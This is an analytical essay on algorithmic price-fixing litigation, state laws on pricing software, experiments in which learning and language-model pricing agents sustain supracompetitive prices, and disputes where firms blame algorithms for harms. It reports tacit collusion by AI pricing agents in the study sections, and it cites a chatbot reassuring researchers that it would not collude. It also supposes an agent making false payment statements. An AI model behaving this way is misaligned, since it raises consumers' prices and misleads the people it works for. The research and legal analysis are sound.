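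After its victory in California, Yardi made the same argument in Seattle. It told the court that its source code confirmed that the software does not rely on competitors' confidential data, as Dixon (2025), in *Yardi Looks To Calif. Win In Wash. Rent-Fixing Suit*, reported. This time the argument did not end the case. On 13 October 2026 the court largely denied Yardi's request for judgment without a trial and allowed the tenants to seek evidence from landlords, according to Riley (2026), in *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*. The tenants have since added more landlords as defendants, Beck (2026), in *Renters Add More Landlords To Yardi Price-Fixing Suit*, reported on 1 December. (In March, Judge Lasnik had dropped some out-of-state companies from the case, but Multifamily Dive reports that this was for lack of jurisdiction.)

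The October ruling means that source code that shows no wrongdoing may not be enough to protect a landlord before anyone has read the landlord's emails. That seems right if the tenants' theory is that landlords agreed to follow a common program, because the code can show what data went in but not what the landlords promised one another. The ruling does not establish that Yardi or any landlord broke the law.

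### When the hub is a language model

A hotel or landlord might one day get its prices from a general-purpose AI model that competitors also use. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal enforcement in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, discussed this possibility in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. He said he was neither making law nor previewing a theory on which the department would bring charges. The speech shows how prosecutors are thinking, but courts don't have to follow it.

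Glad starts with two competitors who give the same model nonpublic data about their prices or capacity and then follow its recommendations. He thinks the key question is what the model did with the data. If each firm understood that its figures would shape the advice the other received and relied on, the antitrust analysis starts with that understanding, which may be enough to settle the case on the right evidence. This is the double layer of knowledge from the Atlantic City complaint, with a language model in place of Rainmaker.

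Glad adds that most AI providers train their models on users' inputs by default, so a model could become a hub if competing users feed it confidential data and know that it trains on their inputs. That knowledge matters a great deal. Suppose two motel owners each paste their bookings into the same chatbot and ask what to charge in August. If the provider later trains a new model on those conversations, one owner's figures might slightly affect the advice the other gets the following year. This would hardly be an agreement, even if both had read the terms of service, because neither has any reason to expect the other to keep prices high. A vendor that built a pricing service on the same model, fed it all its clients' current figures and advertised the fact would be much closer to Glad's concern.

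In Glad's view, intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". Someone who knowingly uses a program to do what they could not lawfully do directly has the necessary intent, whoever wrote the code. So does an executive who sends an AI agent to coordinate with competitors. Glad also notes that a lawyer's approval of the software is no defence, because the government only has to prove that defendants intended the conduct.

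This would cover a principal who uses software to hide an agreement, but it is less clear how it applies to one who is sincerely ignorant. If the owner of a vending-machine business asks her agent only for profit, and the agent emails a competitor to propose a common price for water, she has not knowingly used it for that purpose. Glad also does not explain how competitors could agree "through architecture" when the vendor designed the architecture and its customers may not understand it.

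In the speech, Glad cited the dismissal of the Atlantic City case as an example of what happens when plaintiffs fail to allege a rim (an agreement among the competitors themselves), but the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal two months later.

### State laws that change what plaintiffs must prove

Several states have passed laws on shared pricing software rather than wait for the courts to decide how the Sherman Act applies to it. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers pricing algorithms in every industry if two or more people use them and they draw on competitors' data. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which adds little to existing law. It also prohibits coercing anyone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends.

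Its most important change may be that a plaintiff under California's antitrust law now has to allege only facts that make an agreement plausible, not facts that tend to rule out independent action. That makes a case easier to start, but it would not have helped the California tenants in the Yardi case, because they lost on the evidence, including Yardi's source code, and not on the wording of their complaint.

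New York went further, though only for rented housing. Its law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, prohibits facilitating an agreement among landlords not to compete, including by operating or licensing software for that purpose. It also treats landlords as having made an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or with reckless disregard set rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". This roughly means that the software collects and analyses several landlords' figures and recommends rents.

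Under the second part, following the software's recommendation counts as the agreement, so there is no need to prove a rim, meaning a separate agreement among the competing firms. Reckless disregard is also enough in place of knowledge, so an apartment manager who suspects that her program uses competitors' rents gains little by not asking.

RealPage sued to block that part of the law, and on 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it. She treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects to a degree, so the law needed a reasonable fit with its aim of protecting consumers. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026), she found the fit too loose because the law does not distinguish between public and nonpublic data.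 As she read it, a landlord could break the law by taking the advice of a consultant who had only run advertised rents through a program.

Judge Caproni called the decision a "close call" (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test*, 2026) and found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win (Eslinger, *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*, 2026). The attorney general asked her on 14 October to reconsider, and RealPage had filed its opposition by the end of the month (Monterose, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, 2026). The injunction does not cover the ban on facilitating agreements or stop tenants from suing under the blocked part.

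Connecticut's law, also passed in 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026 and is narrower. It prohibits setting rents or occupancy levels with software that analyses competitors' nonpublic data, so a landlord whose consultant used only advertised rents would not violate it.

New Jersey adopted a similar limit in its Forbidding the Algorithmic Inflation of Rent (FAIR) Act, which the governor signed on 20 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Lowenstein Sandler note that the act's focus on nonpublic information and parallel pricing may make it harder to challenge on the grounds that worked in New York. Information counts as nonpublic if it is not available free of charge, and it stays nonpublic even if a vendor mixes it with public data. The act also addresses the spreadsheet objection by exempting spreadsheets that need a person to analyse them and do not use AI.

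Under the FAIR Act, a landlord violates the state's antitrust law by subscribing to, contracting for or paying for the services of a covered coordinator. A plaintiff would not have to show that the landlord had an understanding with any competitor, or even that it followed the recommended rents. The dispute would instead be about what the software does. A landlord who had never asked would have to find out from the vendor, as the tenants in California did from Yardi. Jersey City's ordinance is stricter about data because it also covers figures from public databases, but the state law may override it.

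## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each owner buys a pricing program from a different company. Neither program receives the other station's confidential figures. Each tracks the price on the sign opposite, tries different prices and increasingly chooses those that earn the most. Two years later both stations charge more than before. Each owner says, perhaps truthfully, that she made no agreement, shared no information and doesn't know why her price went up.

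Economists have mostly studied this possibility in simulations, because firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works.

### A table of 3,375 numbers

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that much of the later research builds on. Two simulated firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each firm picks one of 15 prices in every period. If each firm cared only about its own profit in that period, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

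Each firm leaves its price to a program that uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can face 225 different situations. It keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. The program then repeats four steps:

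1. It finds the row for the last two prices.
2. It charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, or sometimes a random price to see what happens. At first almost all its choices are random, and by the end almost none are.
3. It observes its profit and the competitor's new price.
4. It corrects the estimate in the cell it has just used.

The correction follows this rule:

new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)]

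Here *s* is the situation, *p* the price charged, *π* the profit just earned, and max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′) the highest estimate in the row for the next situation. The learning rate *α* (0.15 in the main runs) sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor *δ* (0.95) sets how much next period's profit counts compared with this period's.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a station earns €100 a day at a high price. Earning that forever is worth 100 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or €2,000, and the estimate for undercutting the station opposite also happens to be €2,000. The program undercuts by chance and earns €130. But the station opposite tends to cut its own price after this, so the best estimate for the next situation is only €1,880. The new estimate for undercutting is

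0.85 × 2,000 + 0.15 × (130 + 0.95 × 1,880) = €1,987

Undercutting now looks slightly worse than keeping the price high. The program has no rule about retaliation, and an owner who opened its table would see only thousands of numbers.

### How much of the monopoly profit the programs captured

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a profit-gain index:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

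Suppose each firm would earn 100 under competition and 150 under monopoly. If it actually earns 140, the index is 80%. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, with 1,000 runs planned for each. The average index was between 70% and 90% for every combination. In the setting they examined most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. The index fell to 16% when they set the programs to give much less weight to future profit.

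They then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own, and both prices usually returned to their earlier levels over the next five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases the forced cut lost money overall. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to collude in the economists' sense, by punishing price cuts, and had left no "trace whatever of concerted action".

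A recent replication casts doubt on whether the programs punish price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, then switched off the learning and tested them. Prices were again high, and a forced price cut by one program again led the other to cut in nearly every pair. But when the researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other still cut its price in 960 of the pairs. Punishing a competitor for charging more makes little sense. In nine pairs out of ten, the programs would have returned to their usual prices from any starting point, so their return after a price cut is weak evidence of a strategy.

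The researchers also calculated the most profitable response to each program. On average, it would have earned 17.5% more than the program's actual partner was earning. In five pairs trained until their behaviour had settled, as in the original experiment, the figure was 10.4%. Prices therefore stayed high largely because neither program had tried the deviations that would have increased its profits.

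Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut further, which the researchers thought hard to explain if the system were just drifting back to its resting point. However, prices also dipped below their starting level after forced increases, so a dip does not show that a program is reacting to a rival's undercutting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also proves that Q-learning firms with limited experimentation can get stuck at high prices because they fail to discover that undercutting is profitable.

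Customers pay too much whether a program keeps prices high by punishing price cuts or because it stopped experimenting too early. The difference matters to an investigator because only the first kind of program contains a strategy that someone might find and show to a court.

### Slow learning in a simple market

In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour. Profits began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. But when the researchers paired trained programs with unfamiliar partners, the index fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, which could still be years at an hourly pace. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) argues that learning can be made faster without building economic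 knowledge into the program.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in real pricing. Other methods often lead to competitive prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of seven other standard learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller wins all the customers. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning kept prices high even when the two products were identical, so the difference in results probably comes more from the learning method than from the kind of market.

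### What language models wrote about price wars

Language models need no such training period. Some airlines already use generative AI in pricing. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in a simulated market for 300 periods. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them that the competitor was a computer. Each agent also wrote itself plans, which it read in the next period.

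Every agent had instructions to put long-run profit first. One prompt added that agents should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged agents to consider risky or aggressive options and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Agents with the first prompt answered correctly when asked whether lower prices sell more, so the second prompt did not add anything they didn't already know about demand.

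A shop owner could write either sentence without a thought about competitors. The wording gives no clue to whether she wanted the result.

Of the 239 sentences in the agents' plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. One agent wrote that it should "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices to protect profit margins". To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced the agent's plan with such a sentence and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by a similar amount. The effect is modest, and the researchers had also erased the agent's other notes, so avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation for the high prices.

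They repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, which gives an index of 43%.

### How easily the result changes

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model, and varied the agents' competitors. Here a patient agent is one instructed to maximise long-term profit.

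| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These figures suggest that high prices may not survive in a market with many different sellers. Profits also depend on which model the sellers use. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers, using inexpensive models from four companies. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit-gain index was 79% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for a DeepSeek model. Sellers using GPT-5 nano gained nothing, because their prices rose above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

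In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest price, and the Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged slightly less and earned more. A rule that punished whoever raised the price first would therefore miss the firms that gained most from the increase.

Technical settings that seem unrelated to competition can also determine whether prices stay high. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents that saw the full history of competitors' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. The second setup costs less to run, so a firm might choose between the two based on its computing bill.

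A firm might not even write its pricing agents' prompts. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automated process revised the agents' prompts to increase profit. The revised prompts included tactics such as keeping a stable discount relative to the competitor. The agents then coordinated more steadily than before, including in markets similar to those they had trained in.

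A warning in the prompt may or may not help. Keppo and colleagues report that agents running on GPT-5 mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. But Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which firms chose quantities instead of prices. In that experiment, outside enforcement reduced collusion, but a prohibition in the prompt did not.

### Petrol stations in Germany

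The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database in real time. Pricing software can therefore track competitors' prices closely without confidential data. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies what happened after such software became widely available in 2017.

No public record shows which stations bought the pricing software, so the researchers inferred this from prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who worked on the study, explain the method in an article with the same title. The researchers looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, how it responded to crude oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures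 came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy software may have better managers to begin with. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of head office's support for it, which should not depend on any one station's manager. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Better forecasting alone would not explain this, because it should also have helped a station whose competitors had no software.

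In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found that margins started to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted pricing programs. This fits the idea that the programs had to learn. The stations also became quicker to match a competitor's price cuts, but not its price increases. The method partly explains this finding, since the study used faster reactions to competitors as one of the signs of adoption, but it doesn't explain why only the response to price cuts changed.

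The researchers could not see which program each station used, which is the study's main weakness when applied to the two owners at the start of this section. If neighbouring stations bought the same program, the vendor may have acted as a hub. The researchers knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software company.

### What the owner knew

Suppose one of the owners bought her program to save time and never thought it could affect competition. She could hardly have foreseen the outcome, since researchers get different results from small changes in the prompt or the data. Even a careful owner who asked the program might be falsely reassured. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

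Another owner chose her program because the salesman promised it would end price wars. She wanted higher prices and got them. But she may lawfully decide on her own not to undercut the station opposite, and using software to carry out that decision does not make it an agreement. Her legal position is worse if she knew the other station was buying the same program and counted on that. Fish and colleagues quote the law firm Winston & Strawn, which calls adopting software with that understanding "a red flag for antitrust concerns".

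A third owner saw her margin grow by 40% and avoided asking why. A court might treat this as willful blindness, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and even knowing exactly how the two programs kept prices high would not amount to one.

So none of these owners needs to prove her ignorance. In most countries, according to Clark and Ershov, a firm does not break competition law just by independently adopting pricing software. New York's and New Jersey's rent laws would not change this even if they applied to petrol, because they target software that combines several firms' data. In the May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said that a company has no serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology. That gives the third owner good reason to ask questions, but weak compliance is not in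 itself price-fixing.

### Auditing the prices

Some economists would therefore test the software instead of looking for an agreement. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and run it in a simulation of the firm's market. But the program may behave differently there. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained programs with unfamiliar partners, with learning switched off, 80% of the price coordination disappeared. A program that had kept prices high for years could look competitive in such a test.

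Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that uses data from the real market. It measures calibrated regret, roughly the extra profit a seller could have made by replacing each price it charged with a better one, given what competitors were charging at the time. A seller passes if its regret is low enough.

Suppose a station pays €1.70 a litre for petrol, charges €1.80 and sells 5,000 litres a day, for a profit of €500. On the same days, a price of €1.77 would have sold 8,000 litres and earned €560. The station's regret at €1.80 is the difference, €60 a day. The auditor calculates the regret for every other price the station charged and takes the average, weighted by how often the station charged each price. A station that was competing hard would have found the lower price, so a large average suggests that something kept it from competing.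 The auditor does not need to show an agreement or ask what the owner knew. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) presents the approach as a possible per se rule, under which failing the test would be enough to establish a violation.

Such a rule would prohibit some conduct that is legal for people. An owner who sets her own prices may legally keep charging €1.80 because she expects the station opposite to match any cut. The test ignores that expectation because it assumes competitors' prices would have stayed the same. One argument for treating software more strictly is that people find this kind of coordination difficult. Calvano and colleagues cite early laboratory experiments in which groups of four or more human sellers almost never managed it, although some later experiments found more coordination.

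The auditor must also estimate how much the station would have sold at prices it rarely or never charged. Under the original proposal, a program that had not collected enough data could fail even if its true regret was low. The refined version allows programs to try fewer prices, but the auditor judges them by the highest regret consistent with their data.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* acknowledges that a seller can also cheat by exaggerating its costs. If the station claims to pay €1.73 a litre, just three cents a litre more than it really does, its profit appears to be €350 a day at €1.80 and only €320 at €1.77, so the regret disappears. An auditor would not notice the false claim from the station's prices and sales alone, and would have to check the fuel invoices.

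## The defence that the algorithm decided

An owner whose pricing program learns to keep prices high has probably broken no law, so she doesn't need a defence. But when software misleads a customer, rejects a job applicant or cuts off a patient's care, the law gives that person some protection, and the deployer needs a defence. The obvious one is that the algorithm decided, which can mean several different things, each with its own weakness.

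| What the deployer means | What it has to show | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The system is a separate actor | That the law treats the system as someone other than the deployer | The system cannot own money or be sued, and it was doing the deployer's business |
| The vendor is responsible | That the vendor's fault caused the harm, and that the deployer could hand over its own duty | The deployer chose the tool, set it up or could have overruled it |
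| A person made the real decision | That someone with authority considered the case and was free to decide otherwise | Records of what she saw, how long she looked and what happened to people who disagreed |
| Nobody can explain the result | Often nothing, if the other side has the burden of proof | A rule that requires reasons, or documents showing that someone did understand |

These meanings can contradict one another. A company that says its doctor made the decision will struggle to also claim that nobody can explain it, because the doctor should be able to.

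### A chatbot's promise about a refund

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it also linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied in time and sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

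British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for all the information there.

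The separate-entity argument is therefore partly Rivers's reading of what the airline said. Air Canada's own argument went further and would have freed it from responsibility for what its human staff told customers.

After the tribunal rejected the argument, Moffatt still had to show negligence, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its information accurate. A deployer that had tested its chatbot and corrected the chatbot's mistakes might have been able to argue that it had taken such care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and replied only that the right answer was elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason for customers to check one part of a website against another.

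Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had also produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that such evidence would not have helped it and used Moffatt's figure. That inference was about the fare, not the chatbot, but a deployer that gives no evidence about its software risks a similar one.

The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada, which sent an employee to represent it, did not make the best case for itself. But better lawyers probably could not have rescued the argument. A chatbot has no money and nobody can sue it, so if it alone were responsible, the customer would have no one to claim from.

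### When the employer and the vendor blame each other

An employer accused of rejecting applicants unfairly can blame the vendor of its screening software. The vendor can reply that it only supplies a tool and the employer does the hiring. If courts accepted both defences, nobody would be liable. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco, tests the vendor's defence.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that federal discrimination law did not cover it, because it was neither an employer nor an employment agency and its customers controlled the hiring.

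Those statutes also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had handed it the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and moving others forward. It made no difference to her that software did the screening instead of a person. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The claims she allowed to proceed allege disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent.

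The agent in this ruling is the company Workday, not its program, so Judge Lin did not have to decide whether an AI system can be an agent in the common-law sense.

To defeat the agency theory, Workday would have to show that its customers kept control of the decision. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that nobody at the employer had read the application, but the employer might still have made the decision by telling the software to reject anyone without a particular licence. The outcome may depend on who set which filter, and an applicant can't tell that from a rejection email.

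A finding against Workday would do little to protect the employer. It would add a second defendant, but the employer would still be liable for what its agent did. The employer's contract might let it recover some of the money from Workday, but that would not affect the applicant's claim.

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and neither ruling decided whether it does.

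### The insurers who say that the algorithm did not decide

Two American health insurers have to defend themselves by arguing that a person rather than an algorithm made the real decision, because their documents told patients that medical staff would decide on care.

UnitedHealth sells private plans under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages the care that patients receive after leaving hospital. It uses a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar earlier patients to estimate how long they will need to stay in a nursing facility. Patients and families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth followed the program's estimates whatever the patients' own doctors advised. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation,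 and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. naviHealth also served another insurer, Humana, which faces a similar lawsuit.

In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let the two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had stated in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care, and a court can ask whether the company kept that promise without reviewing Medicare's rules.

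UnitedHealth Group says in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but may not deny it. According to the company, if a coordinator cannot tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, who applies Medicare's criteria and does not rely on nH Predict. The coordinators use nH Predict to plan a patient's discharge and to help schedule reviews of whether the patient still needs to stay.

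Even if all of this is true, the program could still have a good deal of influence. Suppose it predicts a stay of 17 days for one patient and 30 days for another with the same injury, and the coordinator schedules their reviews to match. The first patient faces a possible denial 13 days sooner. The physician who decides may never see the prediction, but the program has helped set the date of the review.

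HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the program's predictions, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. UnitedHealth denies the lawsuit's allegation that employees had to follow the program or lose their jobs. Proof that managers enforced the target would probably help the patients more than any evidence about how the program calculates, because it would show how free the staff were to disagree.

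The patients' best-known figure, their allegation that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, is weaker evidence. People often repeat it as the program's error rate, but according to the complaint only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and those who did may well have had the strongest cases.

### Doctors and the 1.2 seconds

Cigna's PxDx program (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks bills for care patients have already received. It checks whether Cigna's policy accepts the diagnosis code on a bill for the procedure billed. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the bill goes to one of its doctors, called medical directors, who can approve a denial.

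In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) also reports an allegation that a single medical director rejected 60,000 claims in one month. At that average, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of doctors' time, and 60,000 would take 20 hours.

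Cigna rejects the figure as inaccurate. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it says its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they sign. It argues that they can do this efficiently because the policies already reflect the medical evidence. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A defendant might prefer that a jury not hear that word, but a fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm on any ordinary definition.

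In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. According to Courthouse News, Drozd wrote that it "conflicts with the plain language of the plan and constitutes an abuse of discretion" to read this promise as met whenever a medical director "pushes the button". He assumed that the patients' allegations were true, so he made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did. But his ruling means that a signature alone may not satisfy a promise of human judgement.

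The judge also dismissed the patients' direct claim for benefits, because they had not pointed to terms in their plans that entitled them to the money. Cigna emphasises this dismissal, and notes that ProPublica's article described PxDx as a cheap way to find claims that the company had a right to deny. Many of the denials may have been correct. But the patients' remaining complaint is that Cigna promised them a doctor's judgement and did not provide it, which does not depend on whether a careful doctor would also have denied the claims.

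On 30 October 2026, Cigna patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, according to Hoff (2026), *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

### How a person can sign without knowing

Suppose a woman has an ultrasound scan because her mother and sister had ovarian cancer. Her clinic sends the insurer a bill with the code for a routine examination, and the family history stays in her notes. A program checks the codes against the policy and lists the bill as a mismatch. The insurer's doctor sees only the two codes and the policy, and a denial is right on that information. The doctor would have to open the notes to learn of the family history, but with several hundred more bills in the queue, she approves the denials for the whole batch.

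The company can now say that a licensed physician denied the claim. She had the authority to refuse and the training to understand the case, but she didn't have the one fact that would have changed her mind, and nothing on the screen indicated that it existed.

This arrangement protects nearly everyone. The doctor applied the policy to what she saw, and the programmers only sorted the bills. The executive who approved the system can say that he insisted on including a physician. They are all telling the truth, though none of them knew why the woman had the scan.

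A reviewer who nearly always agrees with a program may still be checking its decisions. A doctor who accepts 99% of the program's suggestions, for example, may be getting only the obvious cases. An outsider can learn more from whether disagreeing takes extra work, as it did for the property managers who used RealPage's software, or puts the reviewer at risk of missing a target or being disciplined.

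An insurer could check whether its doctors really review denials by adding some plainly wrong ones to the queue and counting how many the doctors catch. The test would cost little, but it would create a record, so a company that suspects its doctors would miss most of the wrong denials has an obvious reason not to run it.

### What officials knew about Robodebt

Governments can also blame software for their decisions, even when its calculations are easy to check. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

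A student who earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half, has a yearly income of A$20,800, or an average of A$800 a fortnight. The calculation therefore makes it look as if she hid A$800 of income in every fortnight for which she truthfully reported none. Under the older procedure, staff would have made enquiries with her employer, but under Robodebt she had to find her old payslips and disprove the debt herself.

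A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The government went ahead without changing the law. The commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, "did nothing of substance" when she received information that exposed the illegality. In 2018 an outside law firm also drafted unfavourable advice, but officials never asked for a final version.

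Officials could not credibly claim that nobody could explain the result, because the formula was simple and people inside the government had explained in writing what was wrong with it. They could still say they had no settled legal opinion against the scheme, but only because nobody had asked for the draft opinion to be finished. Leaving it unfinished is about as close as an office can come to the deliberate avoidance that willful blindness requires.

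When a judge approved a settlement of the victims' class action in 2021, he thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The victims appealed after the Royal Commission published evidence of what officials knew, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has abolished one version of the defence by statute. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies when a plaintiff sues someone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The statute applies only to civil cases, so it does not close the gap in criminal law.

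California's AB 316 bars defendants from presenting an AI system as a separate actor but leaves every other defence open. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A defendant may still offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, or how far somebody else was at fault. A deployer can therefore still blame its vendor or say that a person made the decision. The barred argument was the one least likely to work anyway. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* points out that existing state law already made people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

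Foreseeability leaves the most room for this defence. Suppose an agent running a vending-machine business sends a supplier a false statement about a payment, and the supplier loses money by relying on it. The owner cannot defend herself by saying that the agent acted on its own. In a negligence case, though, she can argue that no reasonable owner could have expected the false statement, which has nearly the same effect. Unlike the first defence, this argument depends on evidence. The supplier can answer it with the Vending-Bench results, and it weakens as more such tests are done.

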